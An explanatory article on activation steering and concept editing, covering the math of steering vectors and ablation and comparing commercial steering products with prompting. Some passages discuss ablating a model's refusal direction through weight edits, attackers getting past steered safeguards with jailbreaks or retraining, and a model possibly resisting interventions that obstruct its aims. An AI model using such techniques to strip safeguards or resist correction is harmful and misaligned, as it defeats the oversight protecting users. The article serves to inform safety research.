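# Activation steering and concept editing: product uses compared with safety uses

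## How steering and concept editing change a model

Activation steering and concept editing change a language model's behavior by modifying its internal workings rather than its instructions. Activation steering changes the numbers the model computes while it generates text, and the effect ends when the steering is turned off. Concept editing changes the model's weights, the stored numbers produced by training, to rewrite or remove a fact, concept or ability in every later use. Companies use these methods to adjust a product's tone, persona and refusals, while safety researchers use them to suppress deception and power-seeking or to remove hazardous knowledge.

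Most of the founding work dates from 2022 to 2024. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues showed that adding the right vector (a list of numbers) inside a frozen model could make it produce a chosen sentence, though each vector required a separate numerical search. The same year, Meng and colleagues published a method for rewriting single facts in a model's weights. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) replaced the search with subtraction, taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) reduced the noise by averaging this difference over many examples. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) added a condition that determines when steering is applied. *Refusal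 in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) includes a short proof that one form of steering has exactly the same effect as one form of weight editing.

### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and its value at a given layer is the token's activation there. GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, uses 1,600 numbers per token. The 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 uses 5,120 per token and has 40 layers.

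Each layer contains an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP block, which processes each token separately. Each block computes an update and adds it to the token's activation, so the activation at layer 20 is the token's initial vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token. Because every later layer works from the same sum, a change at layer 13 reaches all the layers after it, and a single small addition can alter a whole answer.

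Steering also relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a model stores a concept such as formality as a direction in the space of activations. A direction is a fixed mixture of the 5,120 numbers and need not match any one of them, just as north-east on a map combines north and east. Activations differ in how far they lie along it. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea back to work on word vectors and image generators, where adding a direction could put a smile on a face. The paper claims that approximately linear structure is common enough for interventions to work, not that the hypothesis holds for every concept, layer or model.

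### Building and adding a steering vector

To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect contrastive pairs: matched texts that differ in that trait and, as far as possible, in nothing else. They run the model on both texts of each pair, record the activations at one layer, subtract, and average the differences:

v = (1/N) × Σ [ h(text with the trait) − h(text without it) ]

Here N is the number of pairs, h is an activation and v is the steering vector. Turner and colleagues got results from a single pair, such as "Love" and "Hate". Adding a vector about weddings to GPT-2-XL at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions in which the two texts differed only in the final answer letter, so that almost everything except the behaviour would cancel out.

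Suppose a model had activations of only three numbers, and two messages, each in a formal and a casual version, gave these values:

| | Formal | Casual | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message one | (5, 2, 4) | (1, 3, 1) | (4, −1, 3) |
| Message two | (3, 1, 6) | (1, 0, 1) | (2, 1, 5) |

The average difference is v = (3, 0, 4). The middle number fell in one message and rose in the other, so it averages to zero. Using many pairs helps cancel changes like this that are unrelated to formality. The length of v is √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, and dividing v by its length gives the unit direction v̂ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The dot product of an activation with v̂, found by multiplying matching entries and adding the results, measures how formal the activation is. For a new activation h = (2, 5, 1), the reading is 1.2 + 0 + 0.8 = 2.

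Steering adds the vector, multiplied by a steering strength α:

h' = h + αv

With α = 0.5, the new activation is (3.5, 5, 3) and its formality reading is 4.5. With α = −0.5, the activation is (0.5, 5, −1) and the reading is −0.5, so the model's text should become more casual.

The push is the same size wherever the activation starts. An activation of (4, 1, 7) already has a reading of 8, which is very formal, and the same addition raises it to 10.5. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) describes this as a major limitation because the method does not adjust for how much of the behaviour is already present, so α alone does not determine how the steered model will behave.

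A larger α can also make a model's answers less coherent and relevant. In *Why Steering Works*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) separately measured a model's leaning towards a concept and its ability to write a coherent, relevant answer as the steering strength changed in two open models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. The leaning grew linearly at low strengths and then levelled off, while the ability peaked near zero and declined on either side. Their explanation is that ordinary activations cluster in a limited region of the space, and a strong push moves them out of it, to values the later layers were not trained on. Changing the weights produced similar curves, so the trade-off also applies to methods other than steering.

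### Taking a direction out

Ablation removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction:

h' = h − (v̂·h)v̂

For h = (2, 5, 1), the reading v̂·h is 2, so ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) and leaves (0.8, 5, −0.6), whose reading is zero. The very formal activation (4, 1, 7) has a reading of 8, so ablation subtracts 8 × v̂ and leaves (−0.8, 1, 0.6), whose reading is also zero. Unlike addition, ablation subtracts an amount that matches each activation's reading. *Evaluating Readability and Faithfulness of Concept-based Explanations* (2024) derives the formula as the smallest change to an activation that brings its reading to zero.

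A reading of zero is not necessarily neutral, though. In the example, formal texts average 6.4 and casual texts 1.4, so an ablated activation has a lower reading than ordinary casual text. Editing one concept can also change another. Suppose politeness lies along (0, 0.6, 0.8). The original h has a politeness of 3.8. Adding half the formality vector raises it to 5.4, and ablating formality lowers it to 2.52. Both changes are simple off-target effects, since neither edit was meant to alter politeness. *PaCE* (2024) illustrates the same problem with "red" and "apple", and proposes splitting an activation into a large dictionary of concept directions before removing any one of them. However, it reports that real concept directions often depend on one another, so the split has no unique answer.

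The number of layers ablated also matters, because if a direction is removed at only one layer, later layers can write it back in. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) therefore ablated one direction at all 80 layers of its model, and ablated a random direction as a placebo. The random ablation changed the wording of 42 of 50 completions in one half of the experiment and 44 of 50 in the other, but the behaviour under study persisted. Ablating the fitted direction eliminated most of that behaviour, leaving nine cases in the first half and five in the second. The placebo lets a reader distinguish the specific effect of removing the fitted direction from the general effect of altering the residual stream.

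### Features, probes and gates

Contrastive pairs require someone to decide beforehand which trait to look for. A sparse autoencoder works the other way round. It is a second, smaller network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a long list of parts, only a few of which are active at a time. Each part is a feature, with an activity of

a = max(0, w·h + b)

where w is the direction the feature responds to and b is an offset, usually acting as a threshold. If a formality feature had w = v̂ and b = −3, the activation reading 2 would leave it silent, and the one reading 8 would give it an activity of 5. Each feature also has an output direction, which the autoencoder uses when it rebuilds the activation. Adding that output direction to the residual stream steers the model just as v did. People, or other models, still have to work out what each feature stands for, and a label can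 be wrong.

A probe is a small classifier that labels an activation without changing anything. The simplest kind compares a reading with a threshold. The midpoint between the formal and casual averages above is 3.9, so a probe with that threshold would classify the activation reading 2 as casual and the one reading 8 as formal. Probes can also be used for steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares 23 methods, one of which trains a linear probe and then uses its weights as a steering vector.

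Gated steering joins the two. In the notation of *GAPS* (2026), the push gains a factor g(h) between 0 and 1 that depends on the activation itself:

h' = h + g(h)αv

A gate that opened only below 3.9 would lift the casual activation from 2 to 4.5 and leave the formal one at 8. Lee and colleagues build their gate from a condition vector, which they compute from contrasting prompts, much like a steering vector. If the activation is similar enough to the condition vector to cross a threshold, g is 1 and the push applies for the rest of the response; otherwise g is 0. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) applies the idea to a safety problem in a very small model. A classifier checks whether a prompt concerns the model's own shutdown. The system steers only if it does and the response needs changing, trying up to five strengths and using the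 smallest that changes the answer enough. A gate limits the damage to unrelated conversations, but it also means that a relevant prompt the classifier misses gets no steering.

### When steering and weight editing are the same operation

Much of the computation inside a layer has the form Wh + b, where h is the activation, W is a weight matrix, and b is a fixed list of numbers called the bias. Steering then adds αv. Because Wh + b + αv equals Wh + (b + αv), Xu and colleagues point out that changing the bias once and saving the model could produce the same result as steering every token at a constant strength. The two are not equivalent when steering applies only to some tokens. Panickssery and colleagues, for example, add their vectors only after the user's prompt, while a permanent bias would also act on the prompt. Gated steering has no fixed bias equivalent either.

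Ablation has an equally exact counterpart. Call the residual stream x just before a matrix W writes to it, and let t be the input to that matrix. The stream becomes x + Wt. Now ablate v̂:

(x + Wt) − v̂v̂ᵀ(x + Wt) = x + (W − v̂v̂ᵀW)t, provided that v̂ᵀx = 0

The term v̂ᵀx is the component of x along the direction (the small ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row), and it is zero if ablation has already removed that component from everything earlier parts of the model wrote. Ablating at run time is therefore equivalent to replacing W with W' = W − v̂v̂ᵀW and running the model normally. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gives this proof. The replacement has to cover every matrix that writes to the stream, which *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists as the token and position embeddings and the output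 matrices of the attention and MLP blocks. Any bias that writes to the stream needs the same correction.

The subtracted part, v̂v̂ᵀW, is a rank-one matrix because each of its columns is a multiple of v̂. If the columns of W are (2, 5, 1) and (4, 1, 7), the two activations from before, the edit subtracts 2v̂ = (1.2, 0, 1.6) from the first and 8v̂ = (4.8, 0, 6.4) from the second. The edited matrix cannot write any formality into the stream, whatever the input.

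*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) calls run-time ablation and weight editing "mathematically identical in effect" but notes that they correspond to different threats. Ablating at run time requires control of the running software, while someone who edits the weights can give the altered file to anybody.

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses this correspondence to edit models more selectively. It writes each edit as ΔW = λukᵀ, where u is the direction to change, k determines which inputs trigger the change, and λ sets its size. Ablation is the special case in which λ cancels the direction completely. Steer2Edit instead gives each attention head or MLP neuron its own λ, based on how strongly that component contributes to the trait on average, and leaves weak contributors unchanged. At equal performance on ordinary tasks, the edited models beat the best steering baseline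 by 17.2% on safety.

For weight changes in general, the correspondence with steering is only approximate. *First-Order Steering* (Kunda, Kurz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a trained weight change, calculates how each activation begins to move as that change is phased in, and averages over many prompts to get a steering vector. Its error bound grows with the square of the strength and with the curvature of the model's response. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows where the correspondence fails. A layer's output is the incoming stream plus the block's update. Steering after the layer acts on the sum and cannot easily separate the two, while a change to the block's output weights can alter only the update. Even so, a trained form of steering, in which the adjustment depends on the activation, came within 0.2% to 0.9% of the accuracy of full retraining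 on average.

Concept editing covers more than permanent ablation. It also includes methods for replacing one fact with another and for training an ability away, which no single steering vector reproduces.

### Cost, access and permanence

Prompting changes the text that enters the model, and fine-tuning continues its training on new examples, usually shifting many weights at once. Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *AI Steerability 360*, a software toolkit from IBM, sort methods by where they act, and describe changes to activations as "ephemeral". The practical differences follow from the place of action:

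| | What it changes | Access needed | Cost | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | Permission to write to the model | Almost none to prepare; extra text to process in each conversation | While the text stays in the input |
| Steering | Activations | The model's internals while it runs | A few minutes of computing; a small extra step for each token | Until someone switches it off |
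| Concept editing | Chosen weights | The weight files | From one calculation to a short training run; nothing extra at run time | In every copy, unless someone undoes it |
| Fine-tuning | Many weights | The weight files and a training set-up | Usually the highest | In every copy, unless someone retrains it |

Steering attracts developers because it usually needs less data than fine-tuning, leaves the weights unchanged and takes little compute to apply, according to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026). The savings can be modest. Panickssery and colleagues built a vector for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 in under five minutes on one graphics processor, while fine-tuning with 1,000 examples took ten minutes on two. Steering also creates an engineering problem that these figures don't reflect. Sun and colleagues point out that fast serving software relies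 on running the same fixed computation every time, which steering interrupts.

Ostermann and colleagues consider reversibility an advantage, particularly in safety-critical settings where an operator may need to turn an adaptation on or off quickly. That is true while the operator controls the machine, but if the purpose is to keep people from getting instructions for a weapon, easy reversal is a defect, because anyone with the weight files can run the model without the steering code. An edit changes the weights themselves, so it is at least included in any copy of the files.

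### Product use and safety use

The formulas above apply equally to product and safety uses. Lee and colleagues use the same mechanism to keep a legal assistant on topic, with the rule "if input is not about legal advice, then refuse", and to refuse hate speech. The uses differ in how serious a failure is and whether anyone is trying to cause one.

If a steering vector meant to keep emails formal fails once in a hundred emails, a customer gets a chatty reply and edits it, and hardly anyone tries to make the vector fail. If a vector meant to suppress destructive actions by a model that runs programs on its own fails at the same rate, a million runs will include 10,000 without the protection, and one may be enough to do serious harm. Some people will also try to defeat the safety measure by writing prompts that get around a refusal or by downloading the weights and retraining them. The model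 itself might resist if training has left it with aims that the intervention obstructs. A tool can therefore work very well for setting the tone of emails and be useless for preventing destructive actions. Many uses fall between these two, such as a companion app used by a teenager.

### Five tests of dependability

A dependable intervention works in realistic use, has few off-target effects, transfers to new situations and model versions, resists pressure, and has a failure rate known precisely enough for the stakes. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing several of these properties together. It fixes the steering strength once for each method, as a company would before release, and then checks control, general ability and robustness without retuning.

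How well an intervention works in realistic use matters because people will rely on it in long conversations and real tasks, where success on short test questions may not carry over. Many steering experiments, including those of Ding and colleagues, have the model choose between fixed answers. Panickssery and colleagues recognized this problem early and also used another model to score free-form replies.

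Off-target effects matter because an intervention that fixes one safety problem but creates another can leave a system less safe than before. To detect these effects, Yang and colleagues track 15 quantities, including fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to harmful requests, and include an unrelated comparison vector built by randomly shuffling the examples. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* that vectors for traits unrelated to refusal can change how often a model answers harmful requests.

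Developers replace their models often, so evidence that a steering method makes one model safer needs to transfer to the next. Results so far give little reason to assume that it will. On a hallucination task in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, steering by averaged differences raised the share of target answers from 58% to 84% in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, but left it at 58% in the 13-billion-parameter one. Further training of the same model may also undo an edit. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) analyses a simplified two-layer model that is trained further after a projection removes a concept exactly. Training can get around the projection only by rebuilding the concept elsewhere in the model, and the paper studies how ordinary training does this. A developer who ablates a direction and then fine-tunes the model would have to look for the concept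 again.

A safeguard needs to resist pressure because attackers search for inputs that defeat it. Ding and colleagues tested steering against role-playing preambles, rewritten templates, translation and encoded text, which are fairly mild compared with what a determined attacker would try. A role-playing preamble cut the control score of the successful 7-billion-parameter case from 0.78 to 0.67, but made almost no difference in Qwen-2.5-7B, where steering had achieved little to begin with.

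Nobody can judge whether a safeguard's risk is acceptable without knowing how often it fails, and small tests provide very little information about rare failures. Panickssery and colleagues used 50 held-out questions for each behaviour, a reasonable number for showing that a method has an effect. But if a safeguard went through 50 independent trials without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Lowering that upper limit to one in 10,000 would take roughly 30,000 trials without a failure, all under conditions similar to those in which the safeguard will have to work.

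## Steering sold to developers, and how it compares with prompting

The general public first encountered steering in May 2024, when Anthropic put an altered version of its Claude 3 Sonnet model on its website for 24 hours. Its researchers had just used a sparse autoencoder to find millions of features in the model. One of these responded to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge, and the researchers increased its strength. When people asked how to spend $10, the altered model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll. When they asked for a love story, it wrote about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In its announcement, *Golden Gate Claude*, Anthropic called the alteration "a precise, surgical change" and stressed that it had neither told the model to play a part nor retrained it.

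The model was funny because it kept bringing up the bridge, but most developers want steering to add a trait only where it helps and leave the rest of the answer unchanged. Companies offering steering as a tool had to show that it could do this better than a sentence added to the prompt.

### Ember, from launch to withdrawal

Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, launched a service called Ember in December 2024. Customers could send requests to the open models Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B and adjust the model's features as it answered. Goodfire said in its announcement that early users included the Japanese internet company Rakuten, as well as Apollo Research and Haize Labs, which both test AI systems for dangerous behaviour.

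A customer could look for features by hand or use a tool called Auto Steer, which needed only a short request such as "be funny". *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a small test of the tool from January 2025, reports that Auto Steer generated texts with and without the requested behaviour, looked for features that separated them, and chose a strength for each feature. This was the contrastive-pair method, but it produced a short list of labelled features instead of one unlabelled vector.

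Ember also offered gated steering. In Goodfire's main example, the system turned up a refusal feature when it detected signs of a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's refusals. Customers could also use features as probes. Goodfire used three features, labelled "partial ownership stakes", "gradual improvement" and "business expansion", to build a classifier that judged the sentiment of financial text with 75% accuracy.

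A month earlier, in *Feature Steering for Reliable and Expressive AI Engineering*, Goodfire had argued that developers spend hours adjusting prompts, and that each change tends to break something that used to work. Fine-tuning, it said, takes skill, money and a carefully chosen dataset, from which the model may still learn the wrong lesson. With steering, developers could instead adjust the strength of individual features. A company with ten groups of customers could keep one prompt and vary the settings for conciseness and technical detail, and a customer service agent could offer bigger discounts when it detected an angry customer. Goodfire expected developers to write a careful prompt first and steer where it fell short, and it recommended fine-tuning for teaching a model new information.

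Adjustable strength is a real advantage of steering, though the post overstates the contrast with prompting. A prompt can ask for "under 50 words" as easily as for "a short answer", so it also offers degrees of conciseness. But prompting doesn't provide a number that a program can raise smoothly for any trait.

Before the launch, Goodfire removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour, and invited safety researchers to request access to them. This was a sensible precaution for a public service, because turning such a feature up might make the model more dangerous. But customers need the same access to turn a feature down, so the removal presumably also took away their most direct way of suppressing those behaviours.

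By February 2026, Goodfire had withdrawn the public service. It had announced a $50 million funding round the previous April. Goodfire added a notice to its old post saying that the demo interface and programming interface "have been deprecated", meaning that it no longer supports them. It gave no reason there, so the withdrawal is poor evidence about whether steering worked for Ember's customers.

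### Steer, Steerling-8B and Clarity

Ramp, which sells corporate cards and expense software, built a public chat tool called Steer. Ramp Labs' *How we built Steer, our interpretability playground* describes the tool as an experiment that brings in no revenue. A user names any concept, and the system computes a steering vector from about 70 contrastive pairs, such as a sentence about tracking receipts and a matching one about tracking workouts. The user can then chat with a model that connects everything to the chosen concept, such as expense management or existentialism, with the steering set to low, medium or strong.

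The engineers' account of getting the product to work is more useful than the product itself. They started with Qwen 2.5 7B, a Chinese model, and found that steering it strongly towards "pizza" could make it switch to Mandarin mid-answer. They also chose their three strengths using the concept "Ramp" and applied them to every other concept. This failed because vectors for different concepts have different lengths, so the same multiplier could have little effect with one concept and ruin the answers with another. When they moved to Google's larger Gemma 3 27B, Qwen's settings were far too strong, and they had to search for new layers and strengths.

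That search covered eight choices of layers at five strengths, or 40 configurations. For each configuration, the team generated answers to eight prompts about each of four concepts, for a total of 1,280 answers. ZenML's *Building an Interpretability Playground with Activation Steering* (2026) reports "1,280 configurations", but that is the number of answers. A language model judged the answers. Steering five widely spaced layers at a strength of 0.75, the highest in the search, produced no unusable answers. Steering twelve neighbouring late layers at 0.55 made 83% of answers unusable, and steering a block of 19 layers at the same strength made all of them unusable.

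No failures in 32 answers is a good result only for a toy, because the upper limit on the failure rate is still about 9%, by the same calculation that gave 6% for 50 trials. Steer's "strong" setting, 1.0, is also beyond the range of the published search. Ramp Labs is open about these limits and says it used the sweep to pick a practical default.

Guide Labs, another start-up, thinks companies should build steering into a model from the beginning. Its *Steerling-8B* (2026) describes an open model with about 33,000 concepts that its developers labelled during training and about 100,000 more that it learned without labels. The model scores each possible next token by adding the contributions from these concepts and a remainder for whatever they miss. On held-out text, the concepts supplied over 84% of the total. An engineer who sets a concept to zero therefore removes a known term from the sum.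 In an ordinary model, an added vector has to pass through all the later layers, with effects that are hard to foresee.

This makes the edit exact, but steering can still lower the quality of the text. *Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts on a model designed for steering, with 20 prompts per concept and another model as judge. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 but lowered the quality score from 1.633 to 1.371, a loss of 16%.

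Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) also reports a test on harmful requests. Suppressing harmful concepts and copying in the concept pattern of a refusal cut the attack success rate, the share of these requests that the model answered, from 80% to 29%. The company says this beat fine-tuning a Llama model on 10,000 examples, but the starting point was a base model with no safety training. All the prompts were harmful, so the test did not measure how often the same edits would block harmless questions. The company acknowledges that it has only begun to stress-test the method.

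Its product, Clarity, opened by invitation in June 2026. It looks like an ordinary chatbot with a button for amplifying or suppressing concepts and a panel for comparing the steered answer with the original. In *Introducing Clarity*, Plant and Guo (2026) amplify "Marine Sea Life" to get more fish into an answer about African animals, but concede that a changed prompt could often do the same. They regard suppression as the stronger use. In their example, a description of a computer scientist assumes the scientist is a man, and suppressing "Person-Role Nouns" makes it gender-neutral. They conclude that one can be more confident about using the chatbot in hiring. One paragraph with different pronouns is weak evidence for that, since a model can write neutrally about computer scientists and still rank women's applications lower.

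### Tests against a plain prompt

None of these companies' posts compares steering with a well-written prompt on the same task, but an outside study, *Mind the Coherence Gap*, does so for Auto Steer. It tested ten requests, such as "be professional", on 30 prompts each, and used a model to score the answers from 1 to 5 for behaviour and for coherence. Adding the request to the prompt matched or beat Auto Steer on most behaviours and kept the text coherent, while Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points. When asked for a creative story about a magical forest, the steered model began "Ideas ideas magical ideas forest ideas creative spark". Using both methods together gave the strongest behaviour, but coherence suffered as it had with steering alone. One person did the study in a week and advises treating the numbers as directional.

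*Mind the Performance Gap* (2026) tested Auto Steer with 14 requests on 171 multiple-choice knowledge questions. This time steering changed behaviour more than prompting did, scoring 3.33 against 2.98 on the smaller Llama model. Prompting still offered the better balance because it left the model's performance unchanged. The two tests differ on which method changes behaviour more, perhaps because they used different tasks, but in both, steering reduced performance more than prompting did.

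Both concern one company's tool, whereas *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) made a much broader comparison. The researchers tried to get two open models, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, to work given concepts into answers to ordinary instructions. They took the concepts, 500 at a time, from a public list of sparse autoencoder features. Most methods learned a concept from 144 examples, half of which expressed it. For each concept, the researchers ran ten instructions at 14 strengths, used five of the instructions to pick the best strength, and scored the method on the other five. For prompting, a language model wrote a prompt about the concept, and the researchers put it before the instruction.

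A judge model gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept (C), how well it addressed the instruction (I) and how fluent it was (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

score = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

The best possible score is 2, and a zero for concept, relevance or fluency makes the whole score zero. A relevant, fluent answer with only a trace of the concept (1, 2, 2) scores 1.5. An answer full of the concept but barely related to the question (2, 1, 2) also scores 1.5, although most product developers would much prefer the first.

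Averaged over two layers in each model, prompting scored 0.894, the best fine-tuning method 0.741, and the best steering method, ReFT-r1, 0.543. Wu and colleagues designed ReFT-r1 themselves, training one vector both to recognise a concept and to produce it. Steering by averaged differences, the method in the earlier formality example, scored 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features, the technology behind Ember, scored 0.165. Prompting also gained far more from the larger model than ReFT-r1 did, which suggests that scale may not close the gap.

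A company that can detect a trait very accurately can't assume that it can also control it. A linear probe separated texts with and without a concept almost as well as any method tested, scoring 0.940 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. When the same probe was used as a steering vector, it scored 0.098 out of 2.

There are fair objections to the benchmark. Many of its concepts are narrow, and Wu and colleagues say that the automatic labels lean towards individual words and miss broader ideas. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) adds that the instructions are a random sample, not chosen to test each concept. Sparse autoencoders can also do better than the benchmark showed. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (2025) selected features by their effect on the model's output, instead of by the text that activates them, and nearly tripled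 the very low scores. The improved scores were still only about half of what prompting achieved on the same model.

### Newer methods that beat the prompt

In 2025 and 2026, the gap between steering and prompting closed, at least on AxBench's own measure. The scores below are for steering at layer 20 (all layers for A-PSR), on concepts each method had trained on.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
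|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.731 | 1.075 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.151 | 0.191 |
| Averaged differences | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| ReFT-r1 (2025) | 0.509 | 0.630 |
| RePS vector (2025) | 0.606 | 0.892 |
| HyperSteer (2025) | 0.742 | 1.091 |
| A-PSR (2026) | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| FLAS (2026) | 1.025 | 1.185 |

A-PSR got there by copying prompting. Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, ran a model on the same answer with and without a steering instruction in the prompt and subtracted the activations, which gave them the prompt's effect on every token. The effect was large on some tokens and close to nothing on others, whereas ordinary steering pushes all of them equally. They then trained a small function at every layer to read the current activation and choose the strength for that token:

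h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + b) · v

The middle part has the same form as a sparse autoencoder feature's activation, so the model is steered only where w·h + b is above zero.

Steering works less well when an instruction has specific content. In tests of formatting instructions, Gemma-2-9B complied 85.7% of the time with prompting and 71.9% with the best version of A-PSR. Some of those instructions ask for a particular number of sections, and a single direction for "has sections" can't specify how many. Combining the prompt with a single-layer version of A-PSR raised compliance to 93.1% with almost no loss of coherence. Goodfire had originally recommended a similar approach.

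*Beyond Steering Vector* (Jin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed vector with FLAS, an extra network that reads a written description of the concept and moves each activation in three small steps, computing a new direction at each step. Once trained on about 16,000 concepts, FLAS can steer towards one it has never seen, a task on which HyperSteer did less well than prompting. On unseen concepts, FLAS clearly beat prompting in the smaller model, scoring 1.015 against 0.762. In the larger model it scored 1.113 against 1.091. That difference of 0.022 is too small to rely on, given that the 95% interval for FLAS's score in the smaller model ran from 0.968 to 1.060.

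These are real advances, and it is no longer accurate to say simply that prompting beats steering, but the new methods may not make better products. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues tested both approaches with their wider set of checks, averaging eleven kinds of damage, from worse mathematics to weaker resistance to jailbreaks. Every steering method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage. In the 2-billion-parameter model, A-PSR raised the concept score by 1.31 points and prompting by 0.96, but A-PSR lowered relevance to the question by 0.48 points and prompting by only 0.11. AxBench's formula can give the less relevant answer a higher score, but a customer who asked a question would probably prefer the more relevant one.

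Yang and colleagues also gave the smaller model instructions in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. Prompting kept all of its overall gain and A-PSR kept 92%, while averaged differences kept 46% and FLAS 43%. This result may understate how well FLAS works, because Yang and colleagues describe training on 500 concepts, and in Jin and colleagues' own experiments FLAS overtook prompting only somewhere between 1,900 and 5,500. Even so, the result matters to a company considering FLAS for customers in several countries.

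### What an average can hide

All the scores so far are averages, and an average can improve even when many individual answers get worse. Suppose a politeness vector raises a politeness score by 2 points on 70 prompts out of 100 and lowers it by 1 point on the other 30. The average gain is 1.1 points, yet nearly a third of the answers are ruder than before.

Studies of real models have found this pattern, including Tan and colleagues (2024) and *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025). They report that a vector's effect varies widely from input to input and sometimes reverses, producing the opposite of the intended behaviour. When the effect is reversed, raising the strength makes the reversal larger.

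Much of that work used multiple-choice questions. In *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Findings of EACL 2026), Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) tested steering on a task closer to a product, summarising chats, news articles and scientific papers. They steered 13 models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, towards a topic, a sentiment, a reading level or toxic language. Steering worked for the first three, but produced toxic language only at strengths that badly damaged the text. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on news articles, a neutral prompt gave an average sentiment of −0.08, where zero is neutral. Asking for optimism raised it to 0.27, and steering at a strength of 2 raised it to 0.79.

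As the steering strength grew, the summaries failed in two stages. At first the model invented facts that suited the requested sentiment, and later it repeated the same few words. The invented facts are more worrying for a business, because a summary containing them still reads well and customers have no reason to doubt it. Steering reading level caused less invention than steering sentiment, as one might expect of a change in style. Steering had few effects on the other properties measured, except that steering toxicity also made the sentiment more negative. Larger models withstood steering better, but they also followed prompts better, so the two methods performed about equally on them. Combining steering with prompting again worked best. Gemma 12B reached a sentiment of about 0.5 at a steering strength of 0.5 when the prompt also asked for that sentiment, and needed a strength of about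 1.5 when it didn't.

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), Anthropic returned to the model from its bridge demonstration and found a different problem. It varied each of 29 features related to social bias and political views from −20 to 20 and measured the effect on bias and general knowledge. The model kept most of its knowledge between −5 and 5, but its accuracy fell sharply outside that range.

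Within the safe range, the features often had effects their labels didn't suggest. Turning up "Gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5 raised the gender bias score by 10% and the age bias score by 13%. A feature for anti-abortion views raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6%, while the feature for immigration raised it by 3.9%. Labels are based on the texts that activate a feature, and Anthropic points out that those texts may not show what turning the feature up does. Customers of a service like Ember faced the same problem when they chose features by name.

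Steering with a feature labelled "Multiple perspectives and balance" lowered the age bias score by 17% and the disability bias score by 7%, without reducing accuracy on the bias test. In a limited comparison, Anthropic found that prompts had similar off-target effects. It concluded that feature steering "may not yet be a reliable way" to make targeted changes, though it had advertised the method as surgically precise five months earlier.

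A later study, *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity*, gives another reason to distrust a falling bias score. It found that steering suppressed stereotyped answers, as intended, in models that had only been pretrained, but mostly suppressed unrelated answers in fine-tuned models, the kind companies sell. The overall measure did not show this difference.

### Why products can live with this, and what developers use instead

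When steering is used to set tone, a company can easily tolerate this variation because users can correct a bad answer. It can choose a strength well below the point where text becomes incoherent, offer only traits that have tested well, and accept that some answers will hardly change. Steer's three presets follow this approach. The company doesn't need to know whether the failure rate is 2% or 5% before releasing a chatbot steered to talk about pizza.

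In other commercial uses, the people affected by a steered model's errors are less likely to notice them. Someone who reads a steered summary instead of the original article won't notice an invented fact, and a job applicant rejected with a model's help never sees its answer.

A simpler reason most developers don't use steering is that they already have prompts. Goodfire had good reason to say otherwise, but it reported in 2024 that its customers were focused on changing prompts and moving to newer models quickly, rather than on fine-tuning. Steering competes well with fine-tuning on speed, but it is poorly suited to frequent model changes. A developer can try an existing prompt on a new model right away, but can't do the same with a steering feature because it belongs to a sparse autoencoder trained on one particular model. When Ramp's engineers switched models, they had to choose layers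 and steering strengths again. Developers who use a closed model usually can't access its activations anyway.

When a prompt isn't enough, developers can fine-tune the model or change how the program picks each word from the model's probabilities. Miehling and colleagues include both methods in their toolkit, along with prompting and activation steering. The experiments above suggest that steering works best at a modest strength, when added to a good prompt.

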